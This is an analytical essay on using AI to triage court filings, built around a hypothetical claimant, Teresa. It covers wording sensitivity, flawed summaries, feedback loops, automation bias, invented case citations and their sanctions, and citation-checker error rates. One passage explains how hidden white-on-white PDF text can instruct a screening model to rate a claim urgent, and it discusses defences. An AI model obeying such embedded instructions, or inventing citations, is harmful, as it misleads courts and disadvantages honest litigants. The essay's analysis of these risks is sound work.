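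The experiment closest to legal triage used complaints that Americans sent to a federal agency about their banks. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI rewrite each complaint in 36 styles and told it to keep every fact. The styles imitated people of different ages, places, education levels and incomes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a commercial model that gives a probability for each option) then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy, or money.

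On average, writing style hardly affected the decisions. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of money awards exceeded half a percentage point in the 1,000 complaints that Priest set aside for the final test. Changing the facts, for instance by adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times the effect of the largest style gap.

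Individual customers fared less evenly. Two versions of the same complaint got different answers on money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% from GPT-5-mini and around 3% from Jev. Those figures look small because most complaints get no money however they are worded. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of all versions. If 3.8% of pairs disagree, then in 1.9% of cases a version wins money and a randomly chosen rewording does not. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives 22%, so a customer whose wording won money would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of losing it with another wording. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-5-mini and 11% to 19% for Jev.

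Some of this disagreement has causes other than style. One is inconsistency, since GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy 2.8% of the time when Priest gave it identical text again. Some rewrites also appear to have changed a fact that could matter. One AI auditor found such changes in 3.3% of them, and another in 11.7%. Leaving out the suspect rewrites barely reduced the disagreement.

Dialect may matter more than these averages suggest. Priest cites earlier work in which language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than they judged people explicitly described as Black.

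As a remedy, Priest also tried having AI rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This shrank GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its income gap by 87%. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and individual decisions became no more consistent.

The evidence for law itself is thinner. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks test models on questions experts have already cleaned up, while people without lawyers bury or omit important facts. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and added typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell in the three small OpenAI models they tested, and the models' ranking changed. With only 100 questions and such small models, the test shows that messy input can lower accuracy but is weak evidence of how much.

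Newer models are not clearly better at handling messy writing. In Priest's test, GPT-5-mini was less consistent than the older GPT-4o-mini, but each model judged rewrites it had produced, so the comparison is rough. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be more consistent.

Suppose the court's software gives Teresa's complaint a priority score of 41 out of 100. A tidy version with the same facts would have scored 55.

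### The summary that leaves out page three

Before anyone reads Teresa's complaint, the court's software condenses it to two sentences: "The plaintiff alleges that a supervisor discriminated against her, shouted at her, gave her unfair shifts and later fired her. She does not state her race, age or any other ground of discrimination." Both sentences are accurate, but a judge who read only them would be right to dismiss the case.

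The summary fails because it reflects what most of the complaint is about. Pages of it describe shifts and shouting, and only a few lines mention the call to the Labor Department. A lawyer would have put those lines first, but Teresa doesn't know they matter most.

A model can also miss a fact because of where it appears in a text. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long text and worst when it was in the middle. Three pages are too short for this to matter much. But if the clerk's office combines them in one file with a fee waiver form and forty pages of pay stubs, Teresa's key sentence ends up in the middle.

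A model may also guess a missing detail when it should point out the gap. In another study that Lou and Shin cite, models silently assumed a missing detail 41% of the time. Teresa doesn't give the year of her dismissal, and a wrong guess could make a timely claim look late.

Good results on other kinds of summaries don't show that an AI will summarize a legal claim reliably. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) mentions a study in which GPT-4's summaries of US Supreme Court opinions rivalled those of human experts and sometimes beat them, but judges state the main point of an opinion outright. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a medical paper, raises a worry closer to Teresa's problem, that putting patient information into a new format may hide or downplay some of it.

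Some judges already use AI summaries in their work. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and most of the 112 who replied use AI at least occasionally. In Judicature, a journal for judges, one federal judge describes testing AI to find exhibits and summarise testimony while preparing findings after a trial. A judge who sat through the trial may notice that the summary has left out an important witness. At screening, the summary may be the first thing the judge reads about the case, so the judge has no memory of the evidence to check it against.

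### The right rule for a different claim

Teresa typed "DISCRIMINATION" at the top of her complaint, so the classifier files it under that heading. The software then applies the rules for discrimination cases, finds no earlier complaint to the EEOC, and flags the claim as premature. That would be correct for a discrimination claim, but she can sue for retaliation under the wage law without going to the EEOC. The software makes this mistake because it sorts complaints by heading, and a judge who construes the complaint liberally must look past that label.

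In a 2025 study that Posner and Saran review, the model Claude 3 sorted British summary judgments (rulings without a full trial) into broad areas of law with about 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, a court sorting incoming complaints would send about one in ten to the wrong place. Accuracy would probably be lower for complaints, because the study used texts written by judges, who usually name the area of law.

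Posner and Saran's experiment shows what can happen when a model applies the wrong rule. They reused a test that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver has injured a passenger, and the judge must choose between Kansas law, which in the test capped the passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state most closely connected to the case, which the test's designers took to be the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran varied the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, and ran GPT-5 on the materials 200 times.

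| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Newer models mostly did better here, with exceptions such as GPT-4.1, which did worse than the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Software can make the same mistake with a claim filed under the wrong heading, by consistently applying a rule that doesn't govern the case.

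The perfect scores do not carry over to Teresa's complaint. The models received findings of fact, a legal brief from each side and the full text of the relevant cases, so lawyers had already identified the competing rules. With her complaint, the software has to identify those rules itself.

### A cut-off that follows the staff rota

Teresa's court gets 100 filings a week and its staff can read 80, like the office in the earlier queue example. That week the eightieth-highest score is 43 and her claim scores 41, so staff don't read it, even though nobody has judged it to be bad. They would have read it in a holiday week with 60 filings.

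Software that scores filings needs a cutoff, and its position determines which errors the court will make. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, because a stricter cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When staff capacity sets the cutoff, nobody makes that choice. A court can test for this by checking whether the cutoff moves when clerks are out sick, since a cutoff based on merit would not.

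A fixed cutoff also lets a small difference decide whether a filing is read. Two filings scored 41 and 43 may differ only by a few misspelt words, but if the cutoff falls between them, only one is read. Averaging several scores for each filing did little to fix this in Priest's experiment. Averaging Jev's probabilities over six orderings of the answer options cut disagreement about money only from 3.3% to 3.2%.

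### The person who signs

Suppose the court requires a clerk to approve every rejection. The clerk sees the score of 41, the heading, the missing agency complaint, the two-sentence summary and a recommendation to dismiss. These are all consistent with one another, because the summary and the missing agency complaint both follow from the same misreading. The clerk can discover the mistake only by opening the complaint and reading to page three.

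Clerks get little reward for checking the rejections an AI system recommends. If 3 in every 100 are wrong and each file takes ten minutes to check, a clerk would need nearly 17 hours to find three mistakes. Psychologists call accepting a machine's advice without checking it "automation bias", and here it would be a natural response to the workload.

The best evidence from courts is more reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research on software that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing, and conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without them. The 70% doesn't measure reliance, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions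 anyway. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction after seeing the software's advice in only 7% of cases. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that the software's influence shrank over time.

I would not transfer that comfort to triage.

 

A bail judge sees the defendant and the charges as well as the score, but a triage reviewer can read the recommendation instead of the claim. People also rely on human advice this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Small trials may also understate the problem. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as becoming more responsive to recommendations as more of their cases carry one. If that is right, a pilot covering a tenth of the caseload will look safer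 than the full system, although the Virginia result suggests the opposite.

Training can change how judges use AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training in using it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. (The assistant, JudgeGPT, is unrelated to the article of that name by Ferrari and colleagues.) In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The specific training steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. These judges had the case in front of them, though, and someone who loses a case can appeal, whereas Teresa would need to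 learn that a ruling exists.

### Retraining on its own rejections

Courts update their software with recent data, and that data includes the software's own rejections. Suppose 10 of every 100 disordered complaints like Teresa's are valid. The first version of the software discards 4 of those 10 before anyone reads them, and staff let the other 6 go forward. If the court records every discard as "no merit", its records show only 6 valid complaints in 100.

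The second version learns from those records. If it also rejects four in ten of the valid claims it has learned to recognise, the records will show 3.6 valid claims in 100, and about 2 after a third version, although the true number is still 10. The recorded chance that such a complaint fails has then risen from 90% to 98%, so with each version the software's confidence in its rejections increases and its decisions match the court's records more closely.

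Marking unread filings as "unread" would break the feedback loop. But the court would then learn whether a claim was valid only for the cases it lets through, which is known as the selective labels problem, so it would need another way to find out about the rest.

### Writing for the machine

Once people know that software screens their filings, some will tailor their writing to it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that lawyers and judges might work backwards to a prompt that yields the answer they want, much as they already shop for a convenient dictionary definition. A claimant could similarly have a chatbot score ten drafts, then file the best one. Cohen-Sasson notes that chatbots supply legal phrasing more readily than relevant facts, so a filter that rewards polish would reward what is easiest to fake. This tailoring probably has the most effect in close cases. *Assessing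 and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which two advocates compete to persuade an AI judge on hard legal questions, chosen because persuasion matters most there.

Honest claimants can lose their place in the reading pile when other people polish their complaints. The office still reads 80 filings a week, so if 20 people move above the cutoff this way, 20 others drop below it. Those others are likely to be people like Teresa, who typed what happened and didn't polish it.

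In the extreme case, a PDF contains instructions that a reader cannot see, for example because they are in white letters on a white background. Software that extracts the text passes these instructions to the language model along with the claimant's story. The model may follow a hidden instruction to rate the claim as urgent, because models do not reliably separate the document they are assessing from the instructions they should follow.

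The obvious defence against hidden text is to turn each page into an image and give the model only what a human reader would see. Rejecting every file with invisible text would be a mistake, because scanning software often adds an invisible text layer to make documents searchable. A crude detector would flag a handwritten complaint scanned at a library. A claimant could also copy hidden text from a shared template without knowing it was there.

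### The reader the court actually has

It is unfair to compare the software with an ideal reader if no such reader is available, and human judges are inconsistent too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in asylum cases differ enormously even when courts assign the cases at random. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. It also cites a finding that parole boards grow harsher until their meal break, along with a reply disputing it.

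In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The judges were more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant, while GPT-4o followed the precedent. The judges' 52% result in the car accident test also suggests that judges depart from the law, but Posner and Saran think that South Dakota's flexible standard allows more than one answer, so some of those departures may not have been errors.

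People also mark down lay writing. Lou and Shin describe a study in which retired judges rated claims without knowing who had drafted them, and gave lower ratings to those written by people without legal training. The lower ratings were partly deserved, because the lay writers left out more of the relevant details. The best evidence that people can read carefully comes from the physicians whose answers stayed steady when the wording changed. But they were answering three yes-or-no questions about each short case, so their results may not apply to a clerk with 80 filings a week.

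Language models also handle messy text better than older software did, according to *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), which concerns patients' accounts of their symptoms. A keyword search for "retaliation" would find nothing in Teresa's complaint, but a language model can connect "you went to the goverment so your done" with a firing that followed a complaint. It also isn't subject to the boredom that can make a human reader miss details in a long document.

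Whether the model makes that connection for her depends heavily on what the court asks it to do. If the court asks for one score or a short summary, the shouting and the shifts can crowd out the rest. The court could instead ask the model to list every event in the complaint, with its page number and any legal claim it might support. Priest found that facts moved decisions far more than style did, which suggests that listing events is the better use of the software. A clerk could then check the entry about the Labor Department against page three in less than a minute.

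## What should a court do with a filing that cites cases that do not exist?

Judges treat invented cases as misconduct and have fined, reprimanded and suspended people over them. But in the best-documented cases they also decided the claim on its own merits, and a program that rejected every filing with a false citation would skip that step. An invented case still seems a better reason to stop a filing than a low score, because anyone can look up whether a case exists and whoever signed the filing should have done so.

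### How a chatbot invents a case

A citation to a US case has a fixed form: the parties' names, a volume number, the series of books that printed the decision, a page and a year. A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, as two senior English judges, Sharp and Johnson (2025), explain in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. Because it has learned the form, it can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist, which lawyers call a hallucinated citation. It may also invent a quotation or misstate what a real case decided.

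Chatbots now cite nonexistent cases less often than they did at first, but progress has been uneven. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that free ChatGPT users got by default between 2023 and 2025, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations that came back. About 25% of the early models' citations were false, compared with 1.2% for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

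Small error rates add up over a document. If each citation has a 6.6% chance of being false, independently of the others, a brief with ten citations has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false one. At 1.2%, the chance is about 11%. Someone can therefore cite an invented case without meaning to deceive, by using a free tool once and not checking the output.

### How many have courts caught?

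Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It listed 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

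The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin adds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November, but on 23 November it held only 117 from the current quarter. At least 33 of the additions were therefore from earlier quarters, and the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

Most of the decisions concern people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, published by the non-profit Free Law Project. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. The pattern in Britain is similar. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October, and a Guardian report quoted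 in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) attributes most of that year's cases to people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals.

These counts don't give a rate, since nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. But they are small compared with the number of people who sue without a lawyer. All 885 American entries, which cover more than three years and include state courts, equal about 2% of the number of self-represented cases filed in federal courts in fiscal year 2025.

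### What happens to lawyers

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan fined them $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith because they made misleading statements to the court about the brief. He also dismissed the passenger's claim because it was filed too late under the treaty on international flights.

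Some later penalties have been much larger. The largest on Vaquill's list is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that rested on them. The judge called this a cover-up. The median is $3,000 among the 158 American entries in which a lawyer had to pay. These figures include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

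The money a lawyer has to pay is often the milder part of the penalty. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor received only a public reprimand because the judge thought the lawyer had already suffered enough professionally.

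Judges often base the penalty on how the lawyer responded once the fake citations were discovered. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming. An Alabama bankruptcy judge reprimanded a lawyer who had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025).

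English courts can also refer a lawyer to the profession's regulator, or to the police in the worst cases. Sharp and Johnson wrote that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers before them. One of the lawyers had represented Frederick Ayinde, and the outcome of his claim matters more for triage than how the court treated her.

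#### The man who needed housing

Ayinde was homeless and had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. According to Ritchie's (2025) judgment in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, doctors had warned the council that he was at high risk of a stroke or heart attack. The council decided that he had no priority need for housing. He slept on park benches and had a heart attack in July 2024.

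In August 2024 Ayinde's lawyers asked the High Court to intervene. Their written grounds cited five cases that do not exist and described the council's power to house him as a duty. In October a judge who did not know the cases were fake gave permission for the claim and ordered the council to house him in the meantime, which it did. Nobody questioned the citations until February 2025, when a new employee at the council asked for copies.

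The parties settled the main dispute. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the council to pay £13,500 of Ayinde's costs because it had ignored the court's orders and never properly defended the claim. Separately, he ordered Ayinde's legal team to pay wasted costs over the fake cases and referred them to their regulators, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He could not establish that AI was to blame, but this did not change the result.

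Software that rejected filings with false citations would have stopped this one in August 2024, while Ayinde was still sleeping outside, even though he had not made the mistake.

### What happens to people without lawyers

American rules impose the same basic duty on people without lawyers. Anyone who signs a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal points are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that New York adopted a policy in 2026 with a model rule that judges can apply to both lawyers and self-represented people. It requires filers to review AI-assisted papers carefully and make sure they contain no fictitious cases. Williams points out that this burden is heaviest for the people least able to carry it.

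In practice, most judges start with a warning. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone*, a Colorado tenant appealed the dismissal of his claims against his landlords, and his brief cited eight fake cases alongside real ones. When the appeal judges ordered him to produce copies of the cases, he admitted that he had used AI and had not checked its work. The judges did not penalize him. Spencer Fane's *Can't Say They Didn't Warn You* gives the reasons: he was contrite, he had no history of doing this, no published Colorado decision had set a penalty, and the landlords' lawyers had neither reported the fakes nor asked for sanctions.

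The judges then read his complaint generously, as they must when the writer has no lawyer. Judge Lipinsky (2024) explains that Al-Hamim lost because the complaint described one allergic reaction on the day he moved in and never mentioned that he couldn't use his bedroom. He raised that point too late for it to count. His claim failed for lack of facts, and would have failed even if the eight fake citations had been real.

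Debtors in a North Carolina bankruptcy case filed eight documents in three weeks, several with false or misleading citations. The judge ordered them to explain. Although they had withdrawn only some of the offending papers, she imposed no sanction after a hearing because they had tried to fix the problem and showed contrition, according to the summary of *In re James Lawrence Bryant, Jr. and Sharon Renea Bryant* (2025).

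Courts usually fine litigants who keep citing nonexistent cases after a warning. A federal judge in Michigan warned a self-represented defendant in August 2025 and fined him $2,900 that December (The Volokh Conspiracy, *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant*, 2025). In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, a Delaware judge required a certification about AI with every future filing and threatened to strike filings or dismiss the suit if it was missing. American courts can also order litigants who persistently abuse the court process to get permission before filing anything new.

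Dismissal is the most severe response. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeal court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000. But *Pro Se Appellant Sanctioned for Citations to Fictitious AI-Generated Cases* (Liu, 2024) lists many other faults in his brief, including a missing signature. He was also appealing a judgment that awarded a worker her unpaid wages, so the dismissal protected a valid claim.

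Courts differ in how lenient they are with people who file without a lawyer. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Dineen Shibata v Kotchka* holds them to the same standard as attorneys. The argument for equal treatment is that the other side has to pay someone to look for the nonexistent cases, whoever invented them. The argument for leniency is that lawyers are trained to check citations and can pay for a legal database, while many laypeople don't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

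### Invented cases in judges' own orders

Judges have made the same mistake. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against a drug company. He withdrew the opinion after a lawyer for the company pointed out that it misquoted cases and misstated the outcomes of others. In July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. He replaced the order after the state's lawyers noted that it named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. The judges said in letters, which Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, that an intern had used ChatGPT in Neals's chambers, a clerk had used Perplexity in Wingate's, and neither draft had gone through the usual checks.

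In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge refused to reopen a divorce and signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that do not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal. In June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new decision and fined the lawyer $2,500.

In each case the losing side found the error by reading the written ruling. If a court rejects a filing because of its score and nobody opens it, there is no ruling to check, so invented reasoning behind the score would probably go unnoticed. Each time, the judges discarded the faulty text and decided the question again, and Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law. Nobody suggested that a party should lose because a judge's order had cited a fake case in its favour.

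### Is a false citation evidence that the claim is bad?

A legal claim depends mainly on what happened, while a citation supports a statement about the law. A complaint in a US federal court does not need to cite any cases. In *Johnson v. City of Shelby* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should not dismiss a complaint for stating its legal theory imperfectly if it alleges enough facts to support the claim. A false citation is therefore a false statement in a part the complaint did not need.

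An appeal brief is different because it argues that a judge got the law wrong, so if every case it cites is fake, it may have no argument left. Even then, the judges hearing the appeal may know the relevant real cases, as they are supposed to.

A false citation could still be a useful warning sign if people with bad claims file more of them. They may, because a chatbot that always tries to give an answer has to invent cases when no real ones support a claim, whereas it can draw on thousands of real cases for an ordinary wage claim. But people with good and bad claims use the same free tools and are equally unlikely to check the citations.

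Nobody has measured how the rate of false citations differs between valid and meritless complaints. Suppose 200 of 1,000 complaints are valid, and false citations appear in 10% of the valid ones and 15% of the others. Then 20 valid complaints and 120 meritless ones contain false citations, so a complaint with a false citation has a 14% chance of being valid, compared with 20% for all complaints. In this example, a false citation is some evidence against a claim, but a court that rejected all 140 complaints would discard 20 valid ones.

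A test that rejects filings for citing nonexistent cases would accept the same facts with no citations. Once people learn this, they can pass by citing nothing or by paying for a better chatbot that invents fewer cases.

### Three rules for the same complaint

Suppose Teresa Boyle, the invented warehouse packer from earlier, asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint. The new version opens with the facts that matter: her employer fired her nine days after she complained to the Labor Department about unpaid overtime. It cites five retaliation cases, two of which don't exist. A careful reader would still let the claim go forward.

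#### Reject the filing

The court's software finds the two false citations and returns or discards the complaint. This takes no staff time and gives people a strong reason to check their citations, but the court misses Teresa's valid claim. She may be able to file again, but she has only two years to sue, or three if her employer broke the law wilfully, so a late rejection could end her claim for good.

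The best argument for rejecting such a filing is that judges must divide their time among everyone waiting to be heard. Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal made this argument in October 2026, in the case of a self-represented man who had used AI to prepare his submissions. She wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who file irrelevant AI-generated material, and will not always have time to explain at length why an argument is baseless. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that a law professor has heard the same concern from judges and tribunal members across Canada.

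Griffin is right about the burden, but she was describing long, irrelevant and incomprehensible filings, and she identified no particular AI error in her ruling. A citation check would not catch most such filings. It would accept a 90-page submission that cites only real, irrelevant cases and reject Teresa's three clear pages. A page limit would reduce the burden more directly.

#### Strike the citation and read the rest

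The court should ignore the two nonexistent cases and anything that depends on them. The facts in Teresa's complaint remain, so her claim goes forward. Someone had to read the complaint anyway, so the only extra work is crossing out two citations.

Canadian judges and tribunals often refuse to rely on fake cases, or on arguments built on them, and go on to decide the dispute. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, lists several such rulings from that year. In a British Columbia property dispute reported by *Canadian Lawyer*, the judge made plaintiffs who had cited fictitious cases pay costs but let a pared-down version of their claims continue.

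The rule can go wrong if the court strikes too little. The lawyers in the Oregon case showed that a false statement of law can remain after its citation is removed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took out invented quotation marks but left the false legal points in place. The court therefore has to strike the false statement as well as the fake case. That is easy in Teresa's complaint, because the judge will know whether federal law protects workers who complain about overtime.

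#### Notify and allow correction

The court tells Teresa which two cases it cannot find and gives her time to replace or remove them. This treats her fairly and teaches her something. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas took this approach with a plaintiff who admitted that AI had invented quotations in a motion. The judge let the plaintiff reargue the point using the actual cases.

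Even lawyers do not always fix the problem when they correct a filing. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations*, on the news site Techdirt, that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief in 2026 that contained more fake cases. A self-represented person might take the notice back to the same chatbot and get more fake cases too.

The more serious risk is that people with valid claims won't reply. Suppose the court sends this notice to 100 of them, and 30 don't reply because they have moved, misunderstood the letter or become discouraged. If the court then closes those cases, it has discarded 30 valid claims over citations it could have ignored.

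The best policy for a complaint is to combine the last two rules. The court strikes the false citations, reads the facts and sends a notice that also works as a warning, but the claim does not depend on a reply. If a brief has no argument left without the fake cases, however, the court should wait for a reply before it decides. If Teresa cites fake cases again, the judge can fine her a modest amount for the carelessness and let her keep her claim.

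### How often are citation checkers wrong?

All three rules assume that the court knows which citations are false. Free tools help a lot with the simplest question, whether a case exists. Free Law Project's citation service compares each citation with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Hicks notes that the service does not check whether a case supports the point made, which takes careful reading.

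Liu and colleagues tested AI models on the harder job of finding several kinds of citation error. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, put errors into half of them, and added 300 case descriptions written by language models. The errors included cases that don't exist, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. Of the 4,499 citations in the set, 1,107 were faulty. The best system, GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4% of the faulty ones. It was good at spotting cases that don't exist but caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. It needed about 15 steps for each excerpt.

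The system also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55%. If this score and the share of errors found cover the same citations, about 59% of the citations it flagged were fine. That percentage would be higher in ordinary filings, because a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty and most courts see far fewer. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may do better. The test also counted small slips that no reasonable court would treat as fraud. The system did find some real citation errors in old briefs by human lawyers.

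Even a good lookup tool will sometimes fail to find a real case, because courts publish some decisions only in paid databases and collections of state court records have gaps. If a tool misses 3% of real cases, a filing with five genuine citations has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a filing with 20 has a 46% chance. Under the rule that rejects filings with unfound citations, the claimant who did the most research would be the most likely to lose the claim. Someone with a subscription could send the court a copy of the missing case the same day, but Liu and colleagues warn that people without one are at a disadvantage.

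A real case cited incorrectly can also look invented. In *In re Bryant*, the debtors cited *Pulley v. Pulley* as volume 254, page 714. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Order Directing Debtors to Appear and Show Cause* (2025) lists it among the false citations, but a footnote explains that the case is real, appears in volume 255 at page 423, and supports the debtors' point about what a valid confession of judgment must contain. A lookup by number would not have found the right case, so someone had to search for it by name and read it.

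Software should therefore report that it could not find a case, and a person should search for the name before anyone calls it fake. Under the rule that strikes a citation, a false alarm does Teresa little harm, because her facts don't need the citation. Striking a genuine case from a brief could make the writer lose the argument, so a notice matters more there.

### Should a court be suspicious of AI-written filings?

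Some courts may prefer to check filings for AI writing, since invented cases usually come from chatbots. Detectors for AI text make mistakes, but false accusations are not the main problem. At the false-alarm rate Shah and Levy found for older complaints, their detector would wrongly flag only about 50 of the self-represented federal cases from 2025.

The bigger problem is that a court learns little about a particular claim even when an alarm correctly flags it as AI-written. Many people without lawyers now draft with AI, and judges dismissed the complaints that looked AI-written only somewhat more often than the rest. A chatbot can also make a confused story readable. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better pleadings from people without lawyers, as well as a brief that made sense at first but cited cases that don't exist, according to Bloomberg Government's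 *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

A detector also misses errors that people make. An Ontario lawyer admitted that he had misdescribed several cases but told the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2026) that he had not used AI. The other side had to deal with the wrong law whether or not he had used it. A court that wants to find false citations can run a citation lookup on every filing, which makes the detector unnecessary.

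Some courts instead ask people to disclose their use of AI. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) reports two federal rulings from that year on self-represented plaintiffs who left out the required certification. One court struck the plaintiff's motion. The other held that the requirement exists to protect the court and is not a tool for striking filings. The second view is better for triage. If an honest disclosure lowered a filing's place in the queue, people would stop disclosing, and the court would lose the one signal it gets without doing any work.

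## Which errors are acceptable, and which decisions can be left to AI?

Any method of sorting claims, whether by people or software, loses some valid ones. How many losses a court should accept depends on how much it costs the court to read a claim and what the claimant stands to lose. A hypothetical example lets us weigh the two.

### Ten thousand filings

Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings a year, of which 500 are valid, and its staff have time to read 3,000. Software picks which 3,000 they read and discards the rest.

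| | Valid | Without merit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed on to staff** | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| **Discarded** | 100 | 6,900 | 7,000 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The software sorted 7,300 of the 10,000 filings correctly, an accuracy of 73%. A program that rejected everything would score 95%. Flawless software would score only 75%, because it would still have to send staff 2,500 filings without merit to fill their time. In this court, the software misses one in five valid claims but scores only two points lower than flawless software.

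The share of discarded filings that had no merit is a flattering measure, because 95% of all filings have no merit and discarding filings at random would score about 95%. A vendor could use it to quote a better number, 98.6%, since 6,900 of the 7,000 discarded filings had no merit.

The software is still far better than chance. If the staff picked 3,000 filings at random, they would find about 150 of the valid claims and miss 350.

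Developers can unintentionally build a program that rejects nearly everything. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) explains that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which in effect means accepting a filing only if it is more likely than not to be valid. Few filings in this court meet that 50% cut-off. When valid examples are rare, one common method often classifies every example as invalid. Elkan recommends having the software estimate each filing's probability of being valid, then setting the cut-off separately, based on how harmful it is to reject a valid filing or accept an invalid one.

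### When is a filing worth reading?

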